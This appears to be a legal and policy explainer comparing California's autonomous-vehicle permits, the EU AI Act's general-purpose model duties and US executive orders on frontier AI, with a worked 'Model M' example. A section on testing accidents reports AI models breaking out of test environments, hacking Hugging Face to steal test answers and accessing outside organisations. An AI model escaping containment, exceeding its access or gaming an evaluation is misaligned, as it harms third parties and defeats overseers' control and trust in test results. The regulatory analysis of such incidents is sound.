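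The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* counts a car as autonomous if its maker designed it with the goal of driving without human control or monitoring, even if a test driver is watching the road. Without this definition, a manufacturer could avoid the rules by describing a future driverless car as a driver-assistance system for as long as it employed someone to supervise it. The DMV can use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage to decide whether a vehicle qualifies.

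### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, held all three permits in October 2023. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a vehicle struck a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023) reported that the pedestrian was seriously injured.

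Cruise met officials from the DMV and the highway patrol the next day and showed them video from the car's cameras. The footage ended at the first stop. According to the DMV, Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again, and the department found out only from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date. The DMV said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it did so because the vehicles were unsafe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver.

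The car had been operating under the deployment permit, not the testing permit. The DMV suspended driverless testing anyway, because the car's behaviour suggested that the test vehicles might also respond dangerously when someone was trapped underneath. The DMV treated the missing footage as a separate danger, because the omission had made it harder to judge quickly whether the cars were safe.

### The rules since April 2026

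On 28 April 2026 the DMV finalised a major revision of its regulations. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that some provisions applied at once and others would follow over several months. The three permits remain, and a company that wants to run a driverless service must obtain them in order. It has to complete a minimum distance at each testing stage:

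| Permit | Who is in the vehicle | Miles before the next stage: cars | Miles before the next stage: heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver, sometimes with unpaid passengers | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless testing | Nobody, or unpaid passengers | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Deployment | Customers or paid cargo | None | None |

Trucks over 10,000 pounds were previously ineligible. At each stage, their makers can now complete up to 400,000 of the 500,000 required miles in other states, if they give California the same reports. Vehicles with a top speed of 20 to 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles of testing before their makers can apply to deploy them.

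These distances are too short to prove that a car is safe. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so 100,000 miles without a death is almost no evidence about a car's risk of fatal crashes. Tests of this length are more useful for finding common faults, such as stopping for no reason.

The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover cybersecurity, remote operations and the company's response to accidents, among other subjects. The department can bring in outside experts to review it. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) contrasts this with federal practice, under which manufacturers have submitted voluntary and mostly general descriptions that do not need the federal regulator's approval. But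 the DMV keeps a great deal of discretion, because its rules do not define "unreasonable risk" and it decides whether an application for a testing permit is sufficient.

A permit also covers only a particular kind of operation. A manufacturer must have its permit modified before it makes any of seven specified changes, such as changing the level of automation or the days of operation. To change the conditions of a deployment permit, it must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 more test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy truck. It can still install ordinary software updates, and must offer them at least once a year when they are necessary.

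People elsewhere may still help operate a "driverless" car. The regulations distinguish remote drivers, who can steer or brake, from remote assistants, who only give the car information or new instructions. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the original proposal would have required a special permit for both groups. Under the final rules, only remote drivers need one, but assistants must hold a driving licence.

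Several changes address problems from the Cruise case. Companies now report more about collisions, as well as hard braking, system failures and vehicles that get stuck. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, its speed, or where and in what weather it operates, without suspending the whole permit. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

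The regulations may not last in this form. Covington reported that the California Teamsters, a trade union, had promised to challenge them in court and that leading state and federal politicians wanted to overturn them.

### Whether separate permits help

Because the permits were separate, the DMV could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023 and still let the company work on the fault with a human ready to intervene. With a single permit, it would have had to either stop that work or find another legal basis for a partial ban. Separate permits also make some violations easy to recognise. An inspector doesn't need to know how the software works to see whether anyone is in the driver's seat or whether passengers are paying.

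They were much less useful for finding out what had happened. The DMV needed 11 days to obtain the full video and another 11 to suspend the permits, although it had met the company the morning after the crash [...]

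## General-purpose models in the EU: duties that reach back into training

A triage tool or a driverless car has one main job, so a regulator can check whether it does that job safely before the public depends on it. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and its developer cannot foresee every use. One customer may use it to write advertisements and another to search for flaws in software. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, says that lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late, after critics complained that the first draft did not cater for models like GPT, and that the argument nearly derailed the law.

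Market entry is also late to start regulating such models. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed cases in which a model under test got into other organisations' computer systems.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models includes duties that concern the training run. But these duties apply only to a "provider", and under Article 3(3) a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by placing it on the EU market.

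### The duties in order of time

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to begin, before the large pre-training run, by estimating the total computation the model will need. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training takes more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is only a guide, and a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules however large it is. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it partly because the smaller models it had looked at came from academics and non-profit groups that trained them only for research.

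Article 51 of the Act itself sets the much higher threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

Slaughter and May argue that the 10^25 threshold may be too wide and too narrow. As models grow, it could cover so many that the Commission cannot supervise them properly. It could also miss small "student" models that learn much of what a large "teacher" model can do, because the guidelines do not count the computation that went into the teacher. Officials can designate a missed model, but only if they know about it, and a developer has no duty to announce a training run that stays below the threshold.

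Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so Recital 112 assumes that they will know before training ends. The Commission goes a little further and expects notice within two weeks if the estimate made before the training run is already above the threshold. The notice is short, giving the estimated computation to two significant figures and explaining how the provider calculated it.

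A provider can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, for example because forecasts suggest that it will perform well below the best models. The provider cannot rely on planned safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If a provider never sends a notice, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

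Article 55 is the most important provision during training, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

Under the Commission's guidelines, this work should begin with the large pre-training run that builds a model's general abilities. The Commission treats that run as the start of the model's life cycle and does not count small experimental runs before it. Anything the same company later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same life cycle. The provider should assess risks continuously throughout, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

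The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific measures. Signing it is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories agree to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life cycle. They also agree to develop a model further, release it or use it only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. According to Soares, they must reassess the risks after a serious incident and add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable.

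This is one of the few rules anywhere that could in theory stop a training run halfway through, but the company decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and no official has to agree before training continues. Slaughter and May point out that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory could in principle follow it and still face a penalty.

The duties in Article 53 apply to all providers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source models that do not pose systemic risk. Before a model enters the market, the provider needs technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training content. Some of this work has to start before or during training, because the documentation must describe the training process,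 the data and the energy used, and the copyright policy has to provide for identifying works whose owners have refused permission for text and data mining. A developer that ignored those refusals while collecting data could not easily remove the works from a finished model.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

The Commission's guidelines give examples of how a general-purpose model enters the EU market. A developer may offer it through a software library, a cloud service or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. The developer may also upload the weights to a public repository, deliver a physical copy or install the model on a customer's computers. Building the model into a chatbot or mobile app that people in the EU can use also counts. So does using the model internally for work that is essential to a product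 or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU, though the scope of this last example is disputed.

None of the examples requires a minimum number of customers. A model can also reach the EU market indirectly. If a developer supplies its model to an American software company, which builds it into a product and sells it in France, the Commission would treat the model as being on the EU market and the developer as its provider. If the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU, the software company would be the provider instead.

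### A duty that depends on a later event

The rules appear to contradict each other. The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Yet a company that is still training a model has not placed it on the market, so it is not yet that model's provider.

Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they enter the market from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. Taken literally, this means that a model in training is not a general-purpose AI model, so Article 52 cannot require anyone to notify the Commission about it.

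The literal reading can account for the forward-looking words in Article 52, which could be meant for models already on sale whose providers know that further training will take them over the threshold. But Recital 112 discusses companies that plan a training run and can tell before it finishes that the model will exceed the threshold, which would be odd if lawmakers had meant the duty to start only after release. The Commission therefore has the better argument about what lawmakers wanted, while its critics have the better argument about the definition. The guidelines do not bind companies or judges, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter.

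The European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines refer to notifying the AI Office about models "to be placed on the EU market". This wording suggests that the duty to notify depends on the company's plans. A developer that intends to place its model on that market would have to send a notice during training or earlier, and others would not. The weakness of this reading is that plans can change and are hard to prove.

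The other duties make most sense as conditions for a later release. A company may train a model without telling anyone how it is managing the risks, but if it sells the model in the EU, it has to show that it assessed those risks and protected the weights from the start of pre-training. It cannot do this work afterwards, so a company that depends on European customers has a good reason to comply early. The high-risk requirements affect the development of a recruitment tool in much the same way.

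This works reasonably well for paperwork and planning, but poorly for harm during training or testing, because the company's liability under the Act would then depend on a later commercial decision. A developer whose model had caused a serious accident in the laboratory could avoid the duties by cancelling the European launch.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year after they took effect. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, evaluate them, and require providers to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request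 for information.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a model still in training. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models that are still being tested. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are of no use against a model that nobody in the EU can obtain, and none of the powers explicitly allows an order to stop a training run. The AI Office's leverage at this stage comes from its ability to make the release difficult, which gives it considerable influence over developers that want to sell in Europe but very little over others.

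The AI Office also has to find out what is happening inside a company before its model has customers. Apart from the Article 52 notice, its best source may be the developer's own employees. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for people who work with providers to report possible violations. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

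The Commission began to use its powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and writes that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Not every provider received a request. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close contact with some developers.

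Some of the questions concerned conduct before release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests covered security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The AI Office can ask this without deciding when its powers begin, because a company that already sells one advanced model has to answer for its security.

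### Accidents during testing

That issue became harder to avoid after two incidents in the summer of 2026. In the first, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, they did this to steal the answers to the test they were taking. In the second, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

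Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, explains that the AI Office sent requests for information because it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Euronews reported no finding that either company had broken the law.

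Lawyers disputed whether the Commission could investigate. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to describe an escaped agent as put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

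The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. A model enters the market only when it is supplied, and OpenAI did not supply its models to Hugging Face, which was the victim of a break-in. The break-in does not become a supply because it affected customers in the EU. Other EU product laws support this reading. Gori notes that under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will.

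The Commission may have a better argument in its own guidelines. It treats everything a company does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of one life cycle, so a test of an unreleased version can belong to the life cycle of a model that is already on sale. The research exemption would not help the company in that case, since it covers only work before market entry. This argument depends on which versions the two companies had already released in Europe and how the escaped models were related to them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

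Some evidence suggests that the Commission already reads the reporting duty this broadly. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby code. According to Soares, the Commission has since acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. If the Act required a report about that accident, at least one Article 55 duty can apply to testing.

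Even a clear victory in court might not prevent the next escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing a restriction can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit would like regulators to spell out in advance what they can require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problems. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

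### Claude Mythos Preview

The case of Claude Mythos Preview showed how little the EU could do before August 2026. In April Anthropic announced that the model was so good at hacking that it posed a global security threat. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to a small group of organisations, mainly in the United States, to find and fix weaknesses in their software. It did not launch the model publicly.

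The European Commission tried for weeks to get access to the model and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, while OpenAI shared its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency had discussed the model with Anthropic but could not test it directly. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it and published its assessment. Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Pisonero Hernández reported.

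It is less clear whether the model was on the EU market. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS doubted that the EU had any authority over the model and suggested that Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research, testing and development before market entry.

The second point is doubtful. Anthropic's partners were using a working model to secure real software, and it is hard to call that developing the model. If Anthropic had supplied it in the same way to a bank in Frankfurt, the Commission's guidelines suggest that the model would have entered the EU market, even with a single customer and no fee. Anthropic's better argument is geographical. If it supplied the model only outside the EU, and no partner built it into a product for European customers, the model was probably not on the EU market. Using Mythos to repair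 a program does not build Mythos into the program. The case would be harder if a multinational partner's staff in Europe used the model.

Whether the model was on the EU market would have made little practical difference in the spring of 2026. Even if it was, and all the resulting duties applied, the AI Office could only ask Anthropic for access, because it could not yet compel the company to provide it or fine it for refusing. Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice and was in contact with the Office under it. GGI, an alliance of professional firms, saw the limited release as the kind of precaution that guidance on systemic risk recommends. So the company may have been following the rules on reducing risk, but the Commission had no means of checking. A Commission spokesman said it would make sure to get access if needed once its powers took effect, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European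 Commission access to new model*. For a model that is not on the EU market, the Commission would still have to establish that those powers apply.

### Model M in the EU

Suppose Model M's developer is American and intends from the start to sell the model in Europe. If it settles its computing plan on 10 December, the Commission would expect a notice by 24 December, before training has started. The developer would report a total of 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP in the notice. Waiting until the model passed 10^25 FLOP would gain the developer very little time, since at the full rated speed of its 100,000 chips this would happen on the fourth day of training.

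| Month | Event | Consequence under the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| December | The developer completes its computing plan | Notice to the Commission within two weeks |
| January | Training starts | The life cycle begins, and with it risk assessment and security measures |
| June | Staff begin using the model | Possible market entry, depending on what they use it for |
| August | Selected partners get access | Market entry if the developer supplies a partner in the EU |
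| September | The model opens to the public | Market entry at the latest, if people in the EU can use it |
| November | An update ships | The same life cycle continues, and the provider updates its documentation |

The developer should have its Article 53 documents and its EU representative ready by August if any of the partners is in the EU. It could gain a month by choosing only partners outside the EU and making sure none of them builds Model M into a product for European customers.

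If the AI Office asked in March how the developer was protecting the weights, a cautious developer would answer, because it would need the Office's goodwill in September. It could also refuse and argue that Model M is not yet a general-purpose AI model under Article 3(63), though it is uncertain who would win. If the developer gave up its European plans in April, the Commission would know that a very large model was in training, how much computation it was using and how the developer had worked that out, but would have no clear power to ask for more information.

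## Executive Order 14110: reporting while a model is still being trained

Executive Order 14110, issued by President Joe Biden on 30 October 2023, was the main American attempt to impose duties on the development of AI. It required developers to tell the government about very large models before and during training, whether or not they planned to sell them. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and its reporting duties no longer apply.

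### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intention to do so. The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order's examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control by deception. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards against such uses.

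Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they kept the weights secure, and the results of red-teaming. Red-teaming is a structured search for flaws, usually by a dedicated team that acts as an adversary. The team might, for example, try to get a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus.

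The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to share the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including tests of whether the model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find exploitable flaws in software or copy itself. The order did not expressly require companies to run these tests, so a company that had not tested for a danger had little to report about it.

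Because such abilities may become apparent only after training, the order set interim computing thresholds, which the Commerce Department could replace. Reporting applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can help with dangerous biology at a much smaller size than a general model.

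A separate duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, even if they had no plans to train a model. They had to report the cluster's location and total computing power if it was in a single data centre, had very fast internal connections and could perform 10^20 operations per second, the rated speed of about 320,000 A100 chips. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

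The order also directed the department to propose rules that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train very large models. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, these rules rested on a declared national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The duties of American developers had a different legal basis.

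### The Defense Production Act

An executive order directs federal agencies, so a president generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government obtain what it needs for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the Act's three remaining titles. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the production of critical goods. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to collect information.

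Biden used only the power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, as law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). It lets the president demand reports and records from any person, and inspect their premises, where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The government must keep most of the information confidential. The maximum fine for refusing to provide it is $10,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. A bill in the House of Representatives would raise the maximum to $100,000.

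This power does not let the government approve or forbid a release. A company that reported alarming test results could have launched the model the next day without breaking the reporting rules. Title I of the Act includes a broader, largely untested power to direct how companies distribute goods and services, but the order did not use it. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, probably under Title I, Rozenshtein called this an enormous escalation.

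### The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

The Commerce Department first sent a mandatory survey, on 26 January 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system. The draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required companies to email the department each quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, were acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.

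The department would then have sent the company questions about the training, the security of the weights and the safety test results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, and 14 days to correct any incomplete answer. After its last report, a company with nothing new to declare would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

The draft also settled some points that the order had left open. The order required companies to report planned training, but its threshold referred to a model that "was trained" with a certain amount of computation. The draft clearly covered future runs. It defined training to include fine-tuning as well as pre-training, but did not specify whether to add together successive runs on the same model. Its definition of a company could include universities and research centres, and unlike the AI Act, it had no exemption for research. Biological models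 were to have a separate survey.

The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly two months' work for one employee. The department noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less computation than the threshold, so the first reports would have been mostly about companies' plans.

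Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as not finalised, based on a copy from November. The department had still not adopted it when Trump revoked the underlying order through Executive Order 14148 in January 2025.

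The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but it did not change the Defense Production Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the president can still demand this kind of information, although Trump's June 2026 order relies on voluntary cooperation. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the administration was still planning to use it in October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. California has also written the order's 10^26 threshold into state law.

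### The argument over a training trigger

A reporting duty that begins with training gives officials time to prepare. Under the 2024 proposal, they could have learned of a training run six months before it started, and used that time to check the company's security or arrange tests of the finished model. The proposal would have applied even if the company never released its model, whereas under the EU rules, cancelling a product launch might end the duty. A large training run is also easier to identify than the start of internal use.

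Computation is a weak proxy for danger, which was a problem for this order too. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected to computing thresholds. The order set a different threshold for biology, which implies that no single figure suits every model.

Supporters can reply that the threshold only determined which companies had to answer questions, so the developer of a large but harmless model would have lost only some staff time. This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covered too much, but it doesn't address the small, dangerous models that the threshold missed. Updating the threshold might not have helped either. The department expected its updates to limit the number of companies covered, which suggests raising the threshold, while better algorithms were reducing the computation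 needed for a given ability.

Critics objected on legal grounds that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, a law about producing goods. Ashley Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025) argues that presidents have traditionally used the Act to secure supplies in a crisis, whereas the order collected information about dangers that might never arise. Mehra is equally critical of Trump's use of the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and Biden's use of it to relieve a shortage of baby formula. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt* also described the AI order as overreach.

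Republicans in Congress took up the issue within weeks of the order. According to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Biden had used the Act for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. Her complaint was more about Biden's priorities than the legal basis.

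The best reply to the legal objection is that the text of Title VII does not require a crisis and explicitly allows the government to study industries. Even Mehra accepts that Biden plausibly derived the disclosure requirements from Title VII. The department argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would increasingly depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure.

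This argument works well for questions about supply and security, but less well for questions about whether a model can copy itself. The department justified those questions by the need to prepare for misuse by foreign adversaries and others. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* treated whether the Act covered the disclosures as an open question, and Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on it. A law from Congress requiring the disclosures would have avoided this dispute and been harder for the next president to undo.

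The risk of leaks is a more serious objection than the paperwork, which is a weak complaint given the department's estimate and the companies' wealth. The reports would have brought together descriptions of how the leading developers protect their weights, which would be very useful to a thief. Confidentiality rules deter officials from disclosing such information but do not stop hackers from stealing it. The department acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

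### Different rules for the government's own use

For AI used by federal agencies, the order based its requirements on how a system was used rather than how much computation it involved. It told the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, to set minimum practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety. These practices could cover even a small program that helped decide who received a benefit, but not a model still in training, however large.

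The order lists practices that the Office of Management and Budget should include, where appropriate, in its guidance to agencies. Agencies would consult the public, check data quality and look for discrimination. They would also tell people when they were using AI, monitor systems in operation and offer human review of decisions that went against someone. The guidance was also to cover systems that agencies bought from private companies. AI in national security systems was to have separate rules.

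These duties suit an agency because it knows what it will use a system for and whom the system will affect. The developer of a general-purpose model often knows neither during training, but it does know how much computation it is using and who has access to the weights. The order required information that each was likely to have. However, these provisions placed no equivalent duties on private companies that used AI to make decisions about people.

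### Model M under the order

Suppose the order were still in force and the department had adopted its 2024 proposal unchanged. Model M's American developer plans to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in January. It finished its computing plan only on 10 December, but it had to reserve 100,000 chips and probably knew the approximate size of the run by the autumn.

| Date | Event | Duty under the proposal |
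|---|---|---|
| 15 October | The developer already plans the January run | Notify the department |
| November | The department sends questions | Answer within 30 days |
| January | Training starts | Send the next quarterly notice on 15 January |
| June | Staff begin using the model | No new duty |
| August and September | Partners, then the public, get access | No new duty |
| November | An update ships | No new duty, unless its training exceeds the threshold |

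Before January, the developer would therefore have had to report the planned run and answer questions about it, including how it would protect the training process and the weights. It would not yet have had red-team results for Model M, but would have had to provide them in response to later questions. The cluster would not have triggered a separate duty, because its 100,000 A100 chips have less than a third of the computing power required.

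The October notice would have come ten weeks before the one the European Commission would expect on 24 December. But if the developer had decided on the run only in December, its first quarterly notice would not have been due until 15 January, by which time training could already have started. The EU's two-week deadline works better in that case.

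## Executive Order 14409 and the 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, more than sixteen months after he revoked Biden's reporting rules. The order asks AI developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models before outsiders can use them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to two models that Anthropic had released that week.

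### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director uses the results to decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.

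This definition doesn't use training compute. That avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds but makes the rule harder to predict, because a developer can't know how its model will score on secret tests until officials share the results.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still under development counts as covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

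The 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), instead counted the 30 days back from public release. If a developer gives partners access weeks or months before the public, the government sees the model before the partners do under the order's wording, but might see it long after them under the other reading. The order sets no date for a model that its developer never plans to release to anyone, although the 2023 order required reports on such models too.

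Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created a permit system anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow one.

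### Mythos Preview and the abandoned draft

The order followed Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to fix such flaws before models with similar abilities became common.

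WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that Amazon's cloud service offered the model in one American region to organisations on an approved list. Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available, though it hoped eventually to release others of similar ability.

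The White House soon opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations to the list, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It cited national security and doubted that the company had enough computing capacity to serve both its existing users and the government. However, according to its notices on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations.

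Meanwhile the Commerce Department was expanding its own testing. On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

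Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but withdrew it. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says the draft would reportedly have asked developers to share covered models for up to 90 days before release. Trump worried that it would hold American companies back in their competition with China. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The version he signed twelve days later cut the period to 30 days but kept most of the rest.

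### The export controls of June 2026

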